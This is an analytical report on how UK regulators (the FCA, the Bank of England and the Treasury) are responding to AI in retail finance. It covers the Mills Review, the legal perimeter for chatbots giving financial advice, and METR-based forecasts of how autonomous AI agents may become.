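The guidance is the Committee's clearest success. The FCA promised it after the MPs reported, according to Latham & Watkins in LawFuel, and published it ten weeks before the deadline. But the guidance may not have settled what standard senior managers must meet.

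In its November statement on agentic AI, the FCA told firms to communicate transparently with customers (O’Hanlon, *FCA emphasises ‘consumer transparency’ in AI expectations*, 2026). It also reminded them that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). A bank executive would already have known that, but she still needs to know how many of an agent's decisions her staff must check, and how often, before she can say she took reasonable steps.

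Critics could make a similar point about cyber risk. On 2 September the FCA published a page on how frontier AI may affect firms' cyber defences, based on what firms had told it. It covers, for instance, the controls and processes firms use to make a model's outputs reliable. Sharing such observations is quick and probably useful, especially to smaller firms. But the page introduced no new rules, guidance or expectations, as Regulation Tomorrow pointed out, so a firm that ignores it breaches no new requirement.

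The authorities have moved least on stress testing. Breeden agreed that it was a valuable way to understand AI's risks and opportunities, and noted that she had discussed its potential in an October 2024 speech. Eighteen months later, the Bank was using scenario analysis to guide its own thinking and make sure its wider stress tests covered a broad range of AI outcomes. It was also working to add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests of the sector. The Bank and its foreign counterparts were developing simulations of AI trading agents to find out when the agents might all sell at once and make a crisis worse.

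The Committee said it wanted to build firms' readiness. The Bank's internal analysis doesn't do that directly, because a pension provider learns nothing from it about its own weaknesses. The cyber and operational tests do involve firms. The Bank has a reasonable excuse for going slowly on the rest, because a stress test needs a credible scenario and nobody yet knows how large numbers of AI agents would behave in a falling market. A test based on a poor guess might give firms false reassurance.

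The Treasury met the deadline for designating suppliers but only part of the demand. On 17 November it added five companies to the four cloud providers it had designated in July, as Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. The other three are Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. BlackRock is listed as a supplier of investment technology to other institutions. Google and Microsoft, two of the four cloud providers, develop AI models, but the oversight covers only specific systemic services, not a company's whole business. No specialist AI developers have been designated yet. The government expects the list to stay short, although the law sets no limit.

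The omission may be correct on the authorities' own test, which is whether a supplier's failure would threaten financial stability. According to Breeden, the FPC judged in April that firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk. If that was still true in November, there was little case for designating a model developer. The Committee had asked for the major AI providers to be designated anyway, presumably so that oversight would be in place before firms came to depend on them.

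It is hard to judge how much credit the MPs deserve for the designations. The Bank had reported in December 2025, before the MPs published, that preparations were advancing, and the first list might have appeared in July 2026 anyway. The Committee's deadline at least gave outsiders a date against which to measure the Treasury's progress.

### Harm already shown and harm forecast

It is harder to show that regulators have exposed people to serious harm than that they have been slow. The evidence of existing problems mostly shows exposure to risk or poor practice, not how many customers lost money. Lawyers have said that the FCA found failings at more than 200 companies, but a failing might be a missing record rather than an unfair refusal of credit. Mills found that about 26% of people trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and that few know they would have no formal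 route to compensation if the advice were bad. Those people are taking a risk, but the survey doesn't show how many have been harmed as a result.

The lack of a count is only weak reassurance, because some of the harm would be hard to see. Suppose a model sets a woman's insurance premium £80 too high because of a pattern in her shopping data. She has nothing to compare the price with, so she never complains, and a regulator that relied on complaints would not learn of the overcharge. This is a reason for the FCA to look harder, but it doesn't show that such cases are common.

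The larger dangers are still forecasts. Mills wrote that shared models "could generate correlated behaviour", and that AI is likely to amplify fraud and cyber risks by 2030. Hillier's warning was conditional on an incident that had not happened. Breeden reported that worries about AI contributed to sell-offs in software shares early in 2026, but the worry was that AI would disrupt the software companies' businesses. It had little to do with how banks and insurers use AI, which was the subject of the Committee's inquiry.

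The FPC's April assessment is the best single piece of evidence against the critics. It also partly supports their case, because the FPC added that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as more firms planned to deploy advanced AI. Whether the authorities can safely wait depends on how quickly they can respond compared with how quickly firms adopt the technology.

The Treasury was slow to designate its first critical third parties, taking eighteen months. If most lenders came to rely on one developer's model within a year, and the Treasury began gathering evidence only once that reliance was clear, a similar delay would mean that regulators did not directly oversee the developer until well after the danger had appeared. Judging the Treasury by its first round is a little harsh, because that round probably took the longest. The second followed about four months later.

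The authorities may also be slow to notice changes in how firms use AI. Their main survey of AI adoption comes out every two years, most recently in 2024. Developers released more than 20 frontier models during the Review alone. The Bank supplements the survey with roundtables and regular conversations with firms, which are quicker but more selective.

Moving early also has drawbacks. Guidance on systems that hardly anyone uses may be obsolete by the time the systems are common, and overseeing a supplier that turns out to be unimportant wastes both the regulators' money and the supplier's. These drawbacks seem modest for what the Committee proposed, since the authorities can revise guidance and the Treasury can limit designation to particular services. They would be a stronger argument against a detailed AI rulebook.

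### Whether the Review answers the complaint

Mills started work in late 2025, before the Committee reported, although the Review is sometimes taken as a reply to the MPs. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) correctly introduces the published Review as following their criticism of regulators. The Committee's inquiry was already under way when Mills started and may have encouraged the FCA to commission him. In the call for input, Mills only noted the Committee's interest in the FCA's current approach.

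The Review looked at 2030 and beyond, so it could not have answered most of the complaint. A lender that used AI to assess borrowers in January 2026 wanted to know what the Consumer Duty required of it that month. Mills recommended clarifying the rules as autonomous systems spread, but gave no date by which that lender would have an answer. The October guidance, which the FCA produced separately, was more useful to the lender. Parts of the Review do deal with the present. Its survey measured what consumers thought in April 2026, and its first recommendation concerns AI services that millions of people already use.

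Mills also partly agreed with the critics. He warned against a "rush to write rules", but in the same passage he wrote that the foundational work for safe adoption "needs to accelerate". An FCA executive for more than seven years, he is unlikely to have written that if he thought the pace was adequate.

The way Mills gathered evidence is also open to criticism. He gave respondents four weeks to answer at least 14 questions, many in several parts, and asked for evidence where possible. One question covered the Consumer Duty, operational resilience, the Senior Managers Regime and the critical third party rules together. A large bank has a department to answer consultations, while a debt charity may have only one policy officer, who would also be answering other consultations that month. Respondents could skip questions, and the Review team's other research partly made up for the short window.

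The short response period still matters, because Mills relied on the absence of calls for a different system. If the people most likely to want changes had the least time to argue for them, their silence is weak evidence that they accept the current system.

The wording of the final report is also weak. The headings use firm verbs such as "secure", "strengthen" and "build", but Mills described the recommendations as "a framework for the FCA to consider acting on". The FCA's Board could briefly discuss the regulatory perimeter, leave it unchanged and truthfully say that it had considered the matter. At least one law firm has read the text as firmer than it is. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* states that the FCA will review the perimeter within three to six months, but Mills could only propose that review.

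Some of this caution arises because a reviewer cannot commit the Board. But the Treasury Committee couldn't bind anyone either, and it still wrote "must" and set dates for two of its three main demands.

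## Whether general-purpose AI services should be regulated as financial services

Mills gave only one recommendation its own deadline, and it concerns companies that the FCA does not authorise. Someone who asks ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about her pension may get an answer much like a financial adviser's. The FCA considers general-purpose chatbots to be outside its remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Critics dispute this reading of the present law, and there is a separate argument about whether the law should change.

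### How the law decides who needs authorisation

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 prohibits anyone from carrying on a regulated activity in the UK without authorisation or an exemption. Breaking this rule is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. An activity is regulated if it appears in the Regulated Activities Order of 2001, relates to a type of investment that the Order also lists, and takes place "by way of business". The FCA explains how it interprets these tests in its Perimeter Guidance Manual (PERG), but the courts have the final say.

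The specified investments include shares, units in funds and rights under personal pensions. The specified activities include advising on investments, arranging deals in them, dealing in them as an agent and managing someone's money. The Order does not cover every combination of activity and investment. Advising a saver to buy a particular fund is a specified activity, but advising her to open an ordinary cash savings account is not. Mills wrote that the problems at the boundary between advice and guidance "apply equally" to savings, pensions, mortgages and debt. That is too strong for cash savings, because anyone may recommend an account without authorisation.

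The FCA separates advice from information in chapter 8 of PERG. Information consists of facts and figures, while advice contains an element of opinion and in effect recommends a course of action. Advice must also concern a particular investment, so telling someone that shares tend to beat cash over 20 years is too general to count. Facts can amount to advice if the speaker selects them to steer the listener's decision.

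The definition of regulated advice is wider for an AI company without authorisation than for a bank. Since 2018, most authorised firms have given regulated advice only when they make a personal recommendation. The older definition still applies to companies without authorisation, and it covers any advice on the merits of buying, selling or holding a particular investment. What an AI company's chatbot tells a user could therefore count as regulated advice even if the chatbot ignored the user's circumstances.

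An answer written by software can still count as regulated advice. The FCA includes interactive software among the ways of giving advice, and generally treats a program's signals to buy or sell a particular investment as advice from whoever provides the program. It makes an exception where the user controls the settings and inputs so closely that the signals are really the user's own. The High Court took a similar view under an earlier Act in 1998, when it wound up Market Wizard Systems, an unauthorised company that sold a program for trading options.

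The best defence for a general-purpose AI service is the business test. For most investment activities, including advising, arranging and managing, a Treasury order narrows this test to companies that carry on the business of engaging in those activities. The FCA takes this to mean that the activities must amount to a business in their own right. Market Wizard sold trading signals, whereas an AI company sells a service that also writes code and translates letters, so its occasional discussion of pensions may not meet the test.

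When the FCA applies the business test, it weighs how continuous the activity is, whether it has a commercial element, how large it is and what share of the company's overall activity it represents. For an AI company, the small share counts in its favour, but the scale does not. If a chatbot had 10 million British users and 1% of them asked it to choose a fund each month, it would answer 100,000 such requests a month. AI companies may be more exposed to regulation over debt advice, because the narrowed test does not appear to apply to advice on how to pay off a loan.

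Separate rules cover financial promotions. A business may not communicate an invitation or inducement to engage in investment activity unless it is authorised, an authorised firm has approved the content, or an exemption applies. This restriction can apply to anyone with a commercial interest of some kind, even if they don't run an investment business. The FCA has used it against people outside the perimeter, including social media influencers it charged in 2024.

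Most large AI developers are American, which matters because the Order excludes some advice from companies that do not give it from a permanent place of business in the UK, provided that the customer approached them without being unlawfully solicited. Whether a developer with a London office can rely on this exclusion probably depends on what the office does. The restriction on promotions applies to messages from abroad if they can have an effect in the UK.

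### One pension and three requests

Suppose a woman of 52 has £40,000 in an old personal pension. She uses a general-purpose chatbot that can operate her web browser. She asks it what a pension transfer is, then which of three funds would suit her, and finally tells it to make the transfer.

| Request | Specified investment | Specified activity | By way of business | Financial promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
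| Explain a pension transfer | Met | Not met | Does not arise | No |
| Choose among three funds | Met | Probably met if it picks one | Arguable | Unlikely, unless somebody pays for the placement |
| Carry out the transfer | Met | Probably met | Arguable, and easier to prove if the company earns a fee | Depends on whether it urged her to transfer |

An explanation of how transfers work is information, and nobody needs authorisation to give it. If a chatbot's explanation leaves out exit charges and the user loses money, she can't take the AI company to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms for free. The Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which pays customers of authorised firms that have failed, would not help either. General consumer law and the law of negligence still apply, but she would have to bring a claim in court.

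The rules would be different if her pension promised a guaranteed income. The Order treats advice on giving up such a promise as a separate regulated activity, so telling her she would be better off leaving the scheme could be regulated even if the chatbot named no new fund. When these benefits are worth more than £30,000, the scheme must also check that she has taken advice from an authorised adviser before it releases the money. The chatbot can't supply that advice, so in that case she couldn't transfer based on its answer alone.

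For the second request, she tells the chatbot her age, her retirement date and roughly how much she could bear to lose. A table of the three funds' charges and past returns would be information. If the chatbot answers that the second fund suits her best, it has recommended a particular investment, which is advice on any natural reading of PERG. The company could argue that she controlled the inputs, but this seems weak because she supplied facts about herself and had no say in how the model weighed them. The company has a much better argument that it does not carry on a business of advising.

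She has no more protection at this point than she had for the explanation, though the decision is far more consequential. If an authorised adviser had named the same fund, the adviser would have had to show that it was suitable, and she could have complained to the Ombudsman. The 2000 Act might let her recover money she had paid, plus compensation, if a court decided that the AI company had been carrying on a regulated activity illegally. She would first have to convince the court of this, and the regulator doesn't currently make that argument.

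When she tells the chatbot to act, whether the activity is regulated depends on what the chatbot does. Listing the steps for her to follow is still giving information. Completing the new provider's forms and submitting them looks like arranging a deal, because PERG's test is whether the transaction would have happened without that involvement. If she had given it standing permission to choose funds and move money between them, it would be exercising discretion, which points towards managing investments. An agent that initiates payments from a bank account may also need permission under separate payments law.

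The Order excludes merely providing the means for two parties to communicate. That exclusion fits a web browser but is hard to apply to an agent that chooses the fund and fills in the application, though the company might argue that it only supplied a tool. The FCA seems to agree that such an agent is more likely to need authorisation. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), the FCA's November statement means that technology companies could become subject to regulation as their products become able to arrange borrowing, facilitate payments and make investment decisions.

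At this last stage she does have some protection, because an authorised pension provider receives her money and owes her its own duties. She could complain to the Ombudsman about the provider's conduct. But a provider that followed a valid instruction may have done nothing wrong, and it is difficult to decide who should pay for an agent's mistake.

In August, a solicitor challenged the FCA's view that people who use general-purpose models do not receive regulated advice. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett (2026) described asking a selection of widely available models for specific financial advice and argued that the FCA's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny". Such an exercise can show that the answers resemble advice, but it reveals little about the business test, so Fatchett's case is probably strong on the activity and weaker on the business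 test. Fatchett also acknowledges "genuine legal complications". Even so, the FCA's view looks too broad if it covers every general-purpose service regardless of what the company earns from the answers.

How a company makes money from an AI service could well decide whether the service should be regulated as a financial service. Mills expected AI services to develop subscription tiers, referral arrangements, paid placement and preferential routing (sending users to favoured providers). A subscription shows that a service is commercial, but it pays for uses such as translation as much as for answers about pensions. A fee for each customer who buys a fund ties the company's income to investment business and makes it harder to describe the recommendation as neutral.

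### The argument for a level playing field

Regulated firms object that rivals can do the same work without the same obligations. An adviser who recommends a fund must be authorised, check that the fund is suitable, comply with the Consumer Duty, answer to the Ombudsman and help pay for the compensation scheme. In International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, the trade body for wealth managers and financial advisers, welcomed Mills's attention to the regulatory perimeter as a way of "maintaining a level playing field for regulated firms". The law firm TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* also describes competitive tension between regulated firms and AI platforms outside the perimeter.

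Firms that bear the cost of regulation want their competitors to bear it too, so their support for a wider perimeter is fairly weak evidence that consumers need one. A stronger argument is that customers have unequal protection. If two people followed the same bad recommendation and each lost £5,000, only the one who used an authorised adviser would have a realistic route to compensation. This difference matters more because many consumers are unaware of it. Only 40% of those in the Review's survey correctly identified that a general-purpose tool came with no formal route to redress.

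The FCA could also make treatment more equal by letting authorised firms do more, instead of regulating chatbots more. Targeted support partly does this, and an executive at the investment company Fidelity told Sanders that it would let providers offer "clearer nudges and guidance at key moments". But recommendations made under targeted support would still be less tailored than a chatbot's, and lighter rules for authorised firms wouldn't protect people who use the chatbot anyway.

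The FCA's distinction between general-purpose and purpose-built tools also gives AI companies a reason not to prepare their chatbots for financial questions. A company that tested its chatbot on pension questions, loaded current tax rules and designed a careful process for users in debt would make the product look more like a financial service. A competitor that did none of this could more easily claim that its chatbot was general-purpose. An authorised firm might also be tempted to send customers to an outside chatbot for the recommendation and handle only the sale itself.

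### The risk of losing free help

Regulation could also deprive people of useful help. Most people get no regulated advice, so the realistic alternative to a chatbot is often a search engine, a relative or nothing. If every recommendation required authorisation, an AI company might well instruct its model to refuse British users' investment questions, because answering them would hardly earn enough to justify the cost. The woman with the old pension might then leave it in a fund with high charges for ten years.

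Industry and regulators both accept that AI could widen access to financial advice. TheCityUK told the Review that some emerging technologies could "radically expand access to advice and planning". Leaders of wealth and advice businesses particularly welcomed the parts of the final report on reducing the cost of advice or offering other forms of guidance, according to Investment Week's *FCA's AI review welcomed as opportunity to close 'advice gap'* (2026). These firms hope to use AI themselves, so their support is not a defence of unregulated chatbots. Greg Davies of the behavioural finance company Oxford Risk warned in International Adviser that giving everyone "a plausible-sounding chatbot" would not close the advice gap.

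How much free help people would lose depends on what the FCA or the Treasury chose to regulate. A rule that covered helping someone choose among three funds would not affect explanations of pension transfers or most jargon, or help with budgeting and cash savings. The fear of losing free help is therefore a good objection to regulating everything a chatbot does with money, but a weaker one to regulating only services that name a particular investment or carry out a transaction. Companies might still refuse requests the rule didn't cover for fear of breaching it, particularly if the FCA left its position vague.

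### What AI companies tell their users

The AI companies' terms place responsibility largely on the user. In the terms in force in 2025, Google told people not to rely on its generative AI services for financial advice. OpenAI told them not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice, and barred them from using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional was involved. Anthropic's consumer terms were the strictest, barring users from relying on its output to buy or sell securities.

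Such terms support the companies' claim that they are not in the business of advising, but whether a service needs authorisation depends on what it does, and a company can't contract out of a criminal prohibition. Forbidding users to rely on answers that a product readily gives is also awkward. Few people would read the terms before asking about a fund. In an FCA survey in July, 44% of younger respondents wrongly thought that AI-generated financial information was regulated.

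The FCA has so far asked for clearer warnings. In *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, an October speech at Bloomberg's UK Policy Series, Rusu (2026) called on AI providers to explain the limits of their models' financial information through "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers". Rusu also accepted that the technology can "significantly widen access" to financial tools and information (quoted in Grice, 2026, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*).

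A good disclaimer could correct the mistaken belief that the FCA regulates an AI service's answer, and unlike terms of service, it would appear when the user needs it. It would not make the answer more accurate or give the user anywhere to complain. The FCA set no deadline, and it has little means of compelling AI companies to act while it regards them as outside its remit.

### What Mills recommended

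Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that the Review found the activity-based foundation of the regulatory perimeter broadly sound, with pressure mainly from general-purpose AI. Mills did not recommend bringing chatbots inside the perimeter now. He asked the FCA to consider reviewing the scale, nature and impact of general-purpose models outside it, and then to decide whether to amend its guidance, recommend that the government change the perimeter, or keep the current approach.

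Some reactions made this sound more definite than it was. The title of *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly* (Stanciuc, 2026) suggests rules for the models themselves, but Mills kept to the principle that the FCA regulates activities, whoever carries them out. John Allan of the Investment Association praised "the FCA's commitment to secure the perimeter", although the FCA had made no such commitment. The lawyer Jonathan Herbst stayed closer to the text, telling International Adviser that Mills was "not proposing an immediate crackdown on Big Tech".

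The perimeter review would examine how people use these tools for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what this means for competition, innovation and growth. It would look for consumer harm, effects on market integrity and signs that companies were exploiting gaps between the rules. It would also assess how far people had moved, or would move, along the autonomy spectrum. Mills wanted lawyers on the team to work out how the tests, including the business test and the rules on promotions and arranging, apply to conversational AI. He therefore regarded the legal position as less settled than the FCA's public statements imply.

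Mills's timetable is slightly unclear. In one place he recommended that the FCA conduct the review within three to six months of the final report, and in another that it have the review "finalised" in that time. On the stricter reading, the FCA should publish its conclusions by 6 January 2027. That is a short time for research across five markets and a difficult legal analysis, though the team could start from the survey Mills had already commissioned.

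Alongside the review, Mills proposed that the FCA monitor how much consumers rely on AI and how the companies make money, and talk to platforms early enough to avoid disruptive intervention later. The FCA would also prepare graduated tools so that it could move from monitoring to supervision, intervention or enforcement, and strengthen its agreements with bodies that have powers outside the perimeter, such as the CMA.

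Mills wanted the thresholds for intervention to be based on evidence of harm, market distortion or arbitrage. This protects useful services from speculative regulation. But harm is hardest to observe outside the regulatory perimeter, because users cannot complain to the Financial Ombudsman and companies do not have to report to the FCA. The FCA would probably need to test the chatbots itself, or persuade the companies to share records of the financial questions people ask.

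### What the new powers would allow

Mills's longer-term proposal involves three statutes or regimes with different reach. The Designated Activities Regime, which Parliament created in 2023, fits the problem best. Once the Treasury designates an activity, the FCA can write rules for anyone who carries it out. The Treasury might designate recommending particular investments through a general-purpose AI service. The FCA could then require the provider to disclose paid placement, keep records and test the service's answers, without regulating the rest of the product.

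That route already exists if the Treasury is willing to use it. Mills wanted the FCA to seek "direct" powers, which would presumably let it act without waiting for a Treasury designation. This would be faster, but it would also let a regulator expand its own remit, a decision now made by ministers who answer to Parliament. Requiring Parliament's approval within a few months might be a reasonable compromise.

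Stronger powers over critical third parties would do less for a consumer who consults a chatbot directly about her pension, because the regime covers services supplied to financial firms. Extending the powers beyond systemic issues, as Mills suggested, might let the FCA intervene when a model used by many lenders treated borrowers badly without endangering the financial system, but it would not bring that consumer within the regime.

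The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 regulates companies' conduct. One part lets the CMA designate the most powerful technology companies in a particular digital activity and impose requirements on how they treat users and other businesses. Another lets the CMA itself decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Mills did not specify in the recommendation which of these powers he wanted the FCA and other sectoral regulators to have.

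The consumer powers seem more immediately useful. The FCA could use them to penalise an AI company that made an apparently impartial recommendation while hiding a payment from a fund manager, without having to prove that the company had given regulated advice. They would not create suitability checks or give consumers access to the Ombudsman. The CMA can already take such a case, so the main gain would be the FCA's financial expertise and perhaps a greater willingness to act. The two regulators might also both pursue the same company, or each leave it to the other.

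The perimeter review itself requires none of this. Mills thought the FCA could use its existing powers to manage the perimeter and provide early clarity through guidance. The FCA could also build on its latest perimeter report, published in March 2026. Law360's *FCA's AI Approach Makes Finance Advisers' Calls Harder* notes that the report set out where the limits of the FCA's remit were under pressure.

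### Whether the perimeter review has begun

As of 5 December 2026, the FCA does not appear to have announced the perimeter review, published terms of reference or released any findings. The earlier end of Mills's timetable passed on 6 October. Officials may be doing the work internally, but outsiders have no stated scope or method to judge it by.

In her October speech, Rusu said the FCA was including six of the seven recommendations in its current work. EconoTimes does not identify the seventh. It might be the perimeter review, given Rusu's other remarks, or the proposed public guidance service, because that would depend on other organisations. Rusu also said the FCA would respond by clarifying the present boundary and "not simply" by widening its remit, as quoted in Professional Adviser's *FCA: Boundary between regulated and unregulated AI financial advice becoming blurred* (2026).

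Three days later, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, went further, stressing that the regulator would not advocate legislative change around AI despite the risks, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). Moving the perimeter requires legislation, so the FCA appears to have set aside one of the three outcomes that Mills wanted it to consider, without publishing the evidence it was supposed to use to choose between them.

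Clearer guidance could still do a lot. A revised PERG could explain when naming a fund counts as advice, how referral fees affect the business test, and when an agent that fills in forms is arranging a transaction. If the FCA concluded that some chatbots already meet the tests, it could enforce the existing law against them. If it concluded that they don't, the woman choosing among three funds would know that financial regulation didn't protect her, and it would be harder to put off asking the Treasury to act.

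## How autonomous financial AI could become by 2030

The sooner AI moves from answering questions about people's pensions and savings to managing them, the more urgently the FCA needs to settle the regulatory perimeter. Mills started from the claim that AI is becoming capable enough to change how firms deliver and control financial services. He did not try to predict which model or developer would lead by 2030.

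### What Mills assumed

Mills expected AI to keep improving rapidly to 2030 and beyond. He pointed to models that accept longer inputs, handle images and audio as well as text, and can spend longer working through a problem before they answer. He also cited Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a system about as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had fallen 280-fold. Firms' total spending on AI still seems to be rising, because they use it for more and harder tasks and have to pay for monitoring it.

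Mills also expected agents to take on longer tasks. Developers make an agent by connecting a model to tools and giving it permission to use them, so that it can update a customer's record or start a payment. Firms increasingly combine several agents, which divide up a task and check each other's work. Mills warned that some products sold as "agentic" are older rules-based workflows with little autonomy. Firms that report using agents in surveys may therefore be referring to these products.

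New designs might remove some weaknesses of current models. Neuro-symbolic systems combine a trained model with explicit rules or formal logic, so a lender might be able to trace a refusal to the rule that caused it. World models predict the effects of an action before an agent takes it, which could stop the agent from emptying an account the day before the rent is due. State space models process long records with less computation than the transformers behind most current models, and could make it practical to screen years of transactions in real time. Continual learning lets a model update itself after deployment, for example as fraudsters change their tactics.

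Regulators should find a neuro-symbolic system easier to audit, but a model that keeps learning may soon differ from the one the bank tested. Mills acknowledged this trade-off and noted that world models have so far progressed mostly in fields such as robotics.

Mills was most cautious about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The final report does not assume that AGI will arrive by 2030, but it does not predict that it won't, so its position has moved less from the wording used at the review's launch than it seems. Mills thought AI could disrupt finance well before it reached that level, and that its capability might already be advancing faster than firms and regulators could respond. If AI began to speed up AI research, they would have even less time to respond.

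Mills treated quantum computing as a separate uncertainty. No quantum computer can yet break the encryption that protects digital finance, but criminals could store encrypted data now and read it later. He advised firms to find and replace vulnerable encryption without waiting for such a machine. The National Cyber Security Centre has proposed completing that work by 2035.

### How long a task AI can finish

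Mills's main numerical evidence about agents comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. He wrote that the length of tasks that agents could finish unaided had been doubling roughly every seven months, and faster more recently. According to a footnote, it rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

METR hires skilled professionals to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It runs each AI agent on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. An agent with a 12-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled professional 12 hours, however long the agent takes.

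A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI agent can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that it is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously, but Mills used it in roughly that way, arguing that longer tasks extend how long an agent can act before a person must take control. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and how long a bank can safely leave one unattended depends on the damage it could do in the meantime.

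Even at a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A bank could plan around that pattern if it knew in advance which tasks belonged in which group.

| Model | When METR reported it | Task length at 50% success |
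|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

Mills's figure for February 2026 matches METR's estimate, but that estimate is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that METR had few tasks that long and more often had to estimate how long they take humans.

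The starting point of Mills's comparison is a bigger problem. A rise from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 23 months implies a doubling about every three months, more than twice as fast as the seven-month doubling time in his main text. That figure comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and describes the trend since 2019. If the comparison starts from o3's 110 minutes instead, the doubling time up to February 2026 is a little under four months. Given Cotra's interval for the end point, it could be anywhere from about two months to six and a half.

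Another reason to be wary of starting at 4 minutes is that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Going from 4 minutes to 30 therefore required little improvement in ability, yet it accounts for nearly three of the seven and a half doublings in Mills's comparison.

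The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats human completion times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times, however, could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR had also warned that its tasks could not give reliable readings above 16 hours. On 20 November it published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

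The same models did much worse on work that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on problems whose answers a computer can check, but this is harder where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

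Tests on real work show a similar weakness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents at OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. The research tasks, which the agents completed just under half the time, are far shorter than METR's working week.

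None of these tests used financial tasks. METR has found similar growth in other domains, though the horizons differ. If finance follows the same pattern, agents should advance fastest on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as reconciling payments or fixing software. They would be slower to take over deciding whether a bereaved customer's complaint deserves compensation, because experienced staff might reasonably disagree.

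### What firms let AI do now

Mills drew evidence on adoption from *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. It found that 81% of firms were adopting AI at some level and 40% had reached more advanced stages of scaling or transformation. More than half of the industry respondents were piloting or deploying agents, mostly with human oversight and limited scope.

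The survey covered retail and wholesale firms around the world, so its 81% is not an estimate for British banks, insurers and advisers. It is also a poor guide to how much work AI does within a firm, because a company where a few staff use it to summarise documents could count as adopting AI. The figure for agents includes pilots, which a bank may abandon, as well as live systems. The 40% is probably the most informative figure, although firms may overestimate how advanced they are.

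Most established uses are internal, including process automation, software engineering and data management. Customer support was the most common customer-facing use, at 74%. Firms told Mills they were also exploring AI in legal services and human resources, and some had introduced systems of several agents for internal processes.

Mills placed most early deployments at the first two levels of the autonomy spectrum, where the human is an operator or collaborator. Software development has gone further, with some coding agents doing most of the work at levels 3 and 4, where developers act as consultants or approvers. This fits METR's results, since programmers can test code automatically and usually restore the previous version if it fails.

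Revolut, the London-based financial technology company, has built its own foundation model, PRAGMA. Mills listed it with models from Stripe, Visa and Mastercard as examples of AI adapted to financial tasks such as payments and fraud detection. Where such a model falls on the spectrum depends on what it can do without human approval. An employee who investigates the suspicious payments it flags is still an operator, but she is closer to an observer if it can block them without her approval.

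The clearest examples of level 5 are on the American investment platforms Robinhood and Public, where customers can connect their own agents to carry out trading strategies according to criteria the customer has set. Robinhood also lets agents spend on a customer's credit card. A customer is an observer if they leave the agent to trade within its limits, or an approver if they ask to confirm each order. These products show that level 5 is technically possible, but we can learn little from them about how many people would use it or how well it serves them.

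Mills sketched how the same progression might work in a bank's efforts to detect money laundering. An analyst now asks AI to summarise a customer's identity file. An investigator might next use it to help build a case, and later let it sort alerts and propose which to escalate. At level 4, the AI would investigate and draft the report to the authorities, and an analyst would approve the filing. At level 5, it would change its own detection strategies and pursue investigations while people watched for deterioration.

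Lenders have long used software to assess some loan applications automatically, and Mills noted that adding AI to this process barely changes the human role. A lender could therefore replace a simple scorecard with a model that nobody can fully explain and stay at the same point on the autonomy spectrum. The FCA would have to look at how firms reach their decisions as well as how much work people still do.

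### What holds firms back

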